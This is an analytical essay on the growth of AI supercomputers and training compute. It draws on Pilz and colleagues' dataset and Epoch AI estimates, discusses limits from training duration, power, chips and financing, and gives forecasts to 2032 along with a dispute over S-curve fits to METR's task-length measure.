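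The machines also have different owners. Governments, whose budgets grew slowly, paid for most TOP500 record holders. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading AI machine of March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. Companies have little reason to enter such machines on the list, since running HPL takes time from paying work and publishing the result reveals their hardware to competitors.

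Pilz and colleagues therefore built their own dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, news reports and TOP500 entries, and included a system if it had at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest one at the time. To measure growth, they used the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran. The table shows some of the leading systems and the paper's extrapolation to 2030. Its power figures include cooling, so Frontier's is higher than the one in TOP500.

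| Leading AI machine | Date | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Jun 2019 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| Frontier | Jun 2022 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | Jun 2024 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| Colossus | Mar 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Extrapolation | Jun 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

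Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally to this growth, each rising 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold, while energy efficiency improved only 1.34-fold.

Pilz and colleagues say the speed of the TOP500's top machine grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. In the records, growth over that period was about 1.7-fold a year, and the 1.45-fold rate matches only the slower growth since 2013. A forecaster who applied that slower rate to Summit in June 2019 would have expected the leading AI machine of March 2025 to be about 8.5 times as fast, but Colossus was 57 times as fast.

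Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The performance of their leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. The true shift toward companies may be larger, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and governments are more open than companies about what they build.

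### The newest clusters

Newer figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. By November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 million. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated a trend to 500,000 in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027, and the largest sites are well ahead of it. But a site may contain several separate clusters, and its owner may never use all of it for one training run.

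The next sites suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. The computing capacity of the largest site would then have doubled every eleven months from November 2026. Companies could still surprise forecasters, as China did with LineShine, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and is hard to hide from satellites.

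### Training compute as a product

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent. The largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All 200,000 chips of Colossus could have done that much work in 73 days:

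200,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6.3 × 10^6 seconds = 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were typically ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Developers could therefore get a one-time tenfold increase in training compute just by using a whole cluster. xAI has probably used up much of this reserve, since a tenth of Colossus would have taken two years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's.

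| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Chips in the leading clusters | × 1.6 |
| Speed per chip at 16 bits | × 1.6 |
| Training time | × 1.4 |
| Utilisation | assumed constant |
| Product of these factors | × 3.6 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | × 5 (90 percent interval 4 to 6) |

Lower precision explains much of the gap between the last two rows. The performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew 3.0-fold a year when each system is measured in its fastest number format, from 32 down to 8 bits. Multiplying this by the growth in training time gives 4.2-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval. Developers cannot keep lowering precision for long, because a number needs at least one bit and they already use 4-bit formats for some work.

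### Two slowdowns since 2018

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5-fold a year. That rate did not last. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after that, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 160 times as much as Grok 4.

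OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. In 2024 Epoch AI analysts Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master as outliers, because most of their compute went into simulating games. They still found a slowdown in 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they appeared. After that, these models' compute grew 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold if the two Go programs are included.

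A plausible cause, according to Sevilla and Roldán, is that early experiments used little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of the GPUs they already had. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to fund and build. Training compute for the largest language models followed a similar pattern. It grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, and faster before that, while language models were catching up with the largest models of other kinds. Both episodes look like S-curves in the share of available hardware that researchers used, on top of steady growth in the hardware itself.

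Sevilla and Roldán compared a single exponential, an exponential with a change of slope, an exponential with both a change of slope and a sudden jump, and a hyperbola. They did not test an S-curve. With the Go programs excluded, the exponential with a change of slope had the best (lowest) BIC, at 201.5, compared with 222.4 for the single exponential and 261.6 for the hyperbola. Adding a jump gave 203.2, nearly as good. For the wider set of notable AI models, none of the alternatives clearly beat the single exponential.

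They also checked their growth rate of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection for December 2023 is between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and they estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took 5 × 10^25. Gemini Ultra was among the models used to calculate the rate, so this is not a true hindcast. Data from before GPT-3 gave growth rates from 3.2-fold a year for notable models to 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates would have produced a forecast between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a much wider range that still contains the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

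Grok 4 has since provided a better test of the trend. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year gives 4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is in that range. Little public information is available on later training runs. The trend gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for December 2026, and Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in about three months, so a larger run than Grok 4's may well have taken place without a public estimate.

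### Spending and operations per dollar

Training compute can also be written in terms of money:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop, uses longer-run averages of 2.5-fold for investment and 1.5-fold for hardware, or about fourfold in total. In both estimates, most of the growth comes from spending.

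A run of Grok 4's size is still cheap compared with the budgets of the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. This is roughly $2 per H100-hour. At 40 percent utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 350 million H100-hours, which would cost about $700 million, not including staff and failed experiments.

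Spending on training can grow faster than the economy only while its share of the economy rises, and no share can rise forever. Once the share is constant, training compute grows only as fast as the economy and hardware together allow. With economic growth of 3 percent a year and hardware improving 49 percent, that is

1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53

or a doubling every 1.6 years, the same pace as the TOP500 record since 2005. If hardware has a ceiling too, as the model of a GPU plateau between 2027 and 2035 implies, growth would eventually fall further.

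Even the figure of 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar is uncertain, because it depends on one new generation of chips. Performance per dollar barely changed from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For longer periods, Epoch AI uses about 30 percent a year.

### A ceiling for each factor

If each factor follows its own S-curve, the factors multiply, so their growth rates add. For logistic curves, the growth rate of training compute is

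g = Σ k_i × (1 − x_i/L_i)

Here x_i is the current value of factor i, L_i its ceiling and k_i its early growth rate. A factor near its ceiling adds almost nothing to g, but the others keep growing. In the stack of supercomputer technologies, by contrast, a new wave replaces an old one and can restore the whole growth rate by itself.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proves, for the simple case of k identical logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints, that their product at first grows k times as fast as a single curve. Growth then slows each time another curve passes its midpoint, and the product levels off after the last one.

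Training time will probably reach its limit first. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year, which moves the date to about 2029 and the interval to 2026 to 2036.

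A simple calculation shows why such a limit exists. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change the hardware during the run. Starting x years before that date gives x years of training, but on a machine that is slower by a factor of exp(−gx), where g is the growth rate of cluster speed. The total is proportional to

x × exp(−gx)

which is largest when x = 1/g. With clusters growing 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92 and the best length is 13 months. Training methods also improve, and a long run is stuck with old ones. Genewein and colleagues put that improvement at about threefold a year, which raises g to 2.0 and cuts the best length to six months. Epoch AI's nine months falls between the two. The ceiling also depends on the other factors: if cluster growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would rise from six months to eight.

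Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. This share seems too high, because run length grew 1.4-fold a year, which is only about a fifth of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

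Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main obstacle after that. The cluster they extrapolate for 2030 would need 9 GW, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers can get around the power limit at one site by spreading a training run over several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The largest possible run then depends on how much power a company can get in total and how well distant sites can work together.

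Chips look less restrictive. A cluster of 2 million chips would use between 1 and 27 percent of world production in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. But finished AI chips also need memory and a package that connects it to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025, ahead of processors. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

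Of the limits on compute growth, funding is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their investment was on course to exceed what their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing and outside investors.

### Will growth slow before 2030?

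In May 2026, Epoch AI made the most detailed case for a slowdown. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The leaders can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If two companies started with a combined 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

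From then on, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. With hardware improving 49 percent a year, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually, reaching $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7 percent of world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

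The slowdown would probably come in stages. Investment by the large cloud companies has been growing about 70 percent a year, which, with better hardware, makes new computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. Training compute should grow at this rate once the leading developers stop gaining share of the new computing power. That could not last long either, since annual investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $14 trillion in 2032. When investment grows no faster than the economy, the rate would drop to about 1.5-fold a year.

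The Information reports a similar concern about capital. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey projects demand of up to 156 GW by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 9 GW cluster projected for 2030 would cost $450 billion, well above the $290 billion that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply for hardware and buildings.

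Campbell Hutcheson disagrees in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), arguing from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's annualized revenue supports his argument, having risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

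These positions are compatible, because Hutcheson is writing about the next few years and the case for a slowdown concerns the end of the decade. Sites already under construction make a sharp slowdown before 2028 unlikely. After that, whether growth slows depends on revenue. A company can raise money for ever larger clusters if the previous ones paid for themselves, but revenue more than tripling in a quarter from a base of $9 billion is no guide to how fast it would grow from $500 billion.

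Genewein and colleagues think that current growth might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that AI progress might equally reach the limits of current methods by then. Epoch AI cautions against treating the slowdown as an abrupt stop, because if investment stayed constant, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and developers could still train new models on the same amount of compute.

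### Three forecasts for 2032

The forecasts below start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, at an estimated cost of $700 million. Operations per dollar rise 1.49-fold a year unless the table gives another rate. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, spending on the largest run must at first rise 3.36-fold a year.

In forecasts where spending levels off, it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of $100 billion per training run, twice what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. The curve passes its midpoint in August 2029. The last forecast adds a new hardware technology that takes over in July 2029 and doubles operations per dollar every year.

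| Assumption | Spending on the 2032 run | July 2028, FLOP | July 2030, FLOP | July 2032, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | $3.4 trillion | 6.3 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3.9 × 10^31 |
| Spending levels off | $97 billion | 5.0 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^30 |
| Spending levels off, new hardware wave | $97 billion | 5.0 × 10^28 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^30 |

The exponential and levelling curves differ by only 26 percent in 2028, but by a factor of four in 2030 and 35 in 2032. At the end of the levelling forecast, training compute is growing just 1.5-fold a year, although by then it is more than 2,000 times Grok 4's.

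The exponential forecast is not credible as far out as 2032. A single training run would then cost about 3 percent of today's world output. Even if efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, the run would also need roughly 700 GW for nine months at 16-bit precision, which is more than the average electricity use of the United States. Under the levelling forecast, a run would need about 20 GW, so power might limit training before a $100 billion budget did.

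The new hardware increases the compute of the 2032 run by a factor of only 2.4, because it contributes for only three years and replaces hardware that was already improving. If its operations per dollar tripled every year, the 2032 run would reach 9 × 10^30 FLOP. To restore the exponential's growth rate with constant spending, its operations per dollar would have to increase fivefold each year.

The ceiling on spending matters more. With a ceiling of $30 billion, the levelling forecast for 2032 is 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP, and with $300 billion it is 3.2 × 10^30. Past training costs cannot show which ceiling is right, because $700 million is still below 1 percent of a $100 billion ceiling. A better estimate has to come from what companies expect to earn, how much they can borrow and how much electricity they can buy.

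### S-curves fitted to AI capabilities

A dispute in 2026 tested the same method on AI capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that this task length had doubled every seven months since 2019 and saw no sign of levelling off. A sigmoid fitted to its data had its midpoint far in the future.

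In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reached a different result from the same kind of data by fitting a sigmoid to 15 leading models. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of task length, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to task length itself, which gives the newest models far more weight. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not try to minimise that kind of error.

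They also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train for in 2024. The model multiplies the two curves, just as training compute is the product of its factors. The curve for basic ability reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning in June 2026. The newest model in the data dates from November 2025, so the second midpoint is a forecast, and the ceiling for reasoning is poorly determined. The two-curve model and METR's exponential give similar results until about July 2026 and then diverge.

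The single sigmoid has already failed. Task length was a matter of hours at the curve's midpoint in June 2025, and the curve can never exceed twice its value there. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements in 2026 includes the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a job that would take a person far longer than that limit. One success does not show how often a model would succeed at such tasks, but progress on other measures has not levelled off either. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

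The two-curve model is harder to reject, because its forecast began to differ from METR's only a few months ago. Ge and colleagues presented it as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential and did not claim to have shown that progress would stop.
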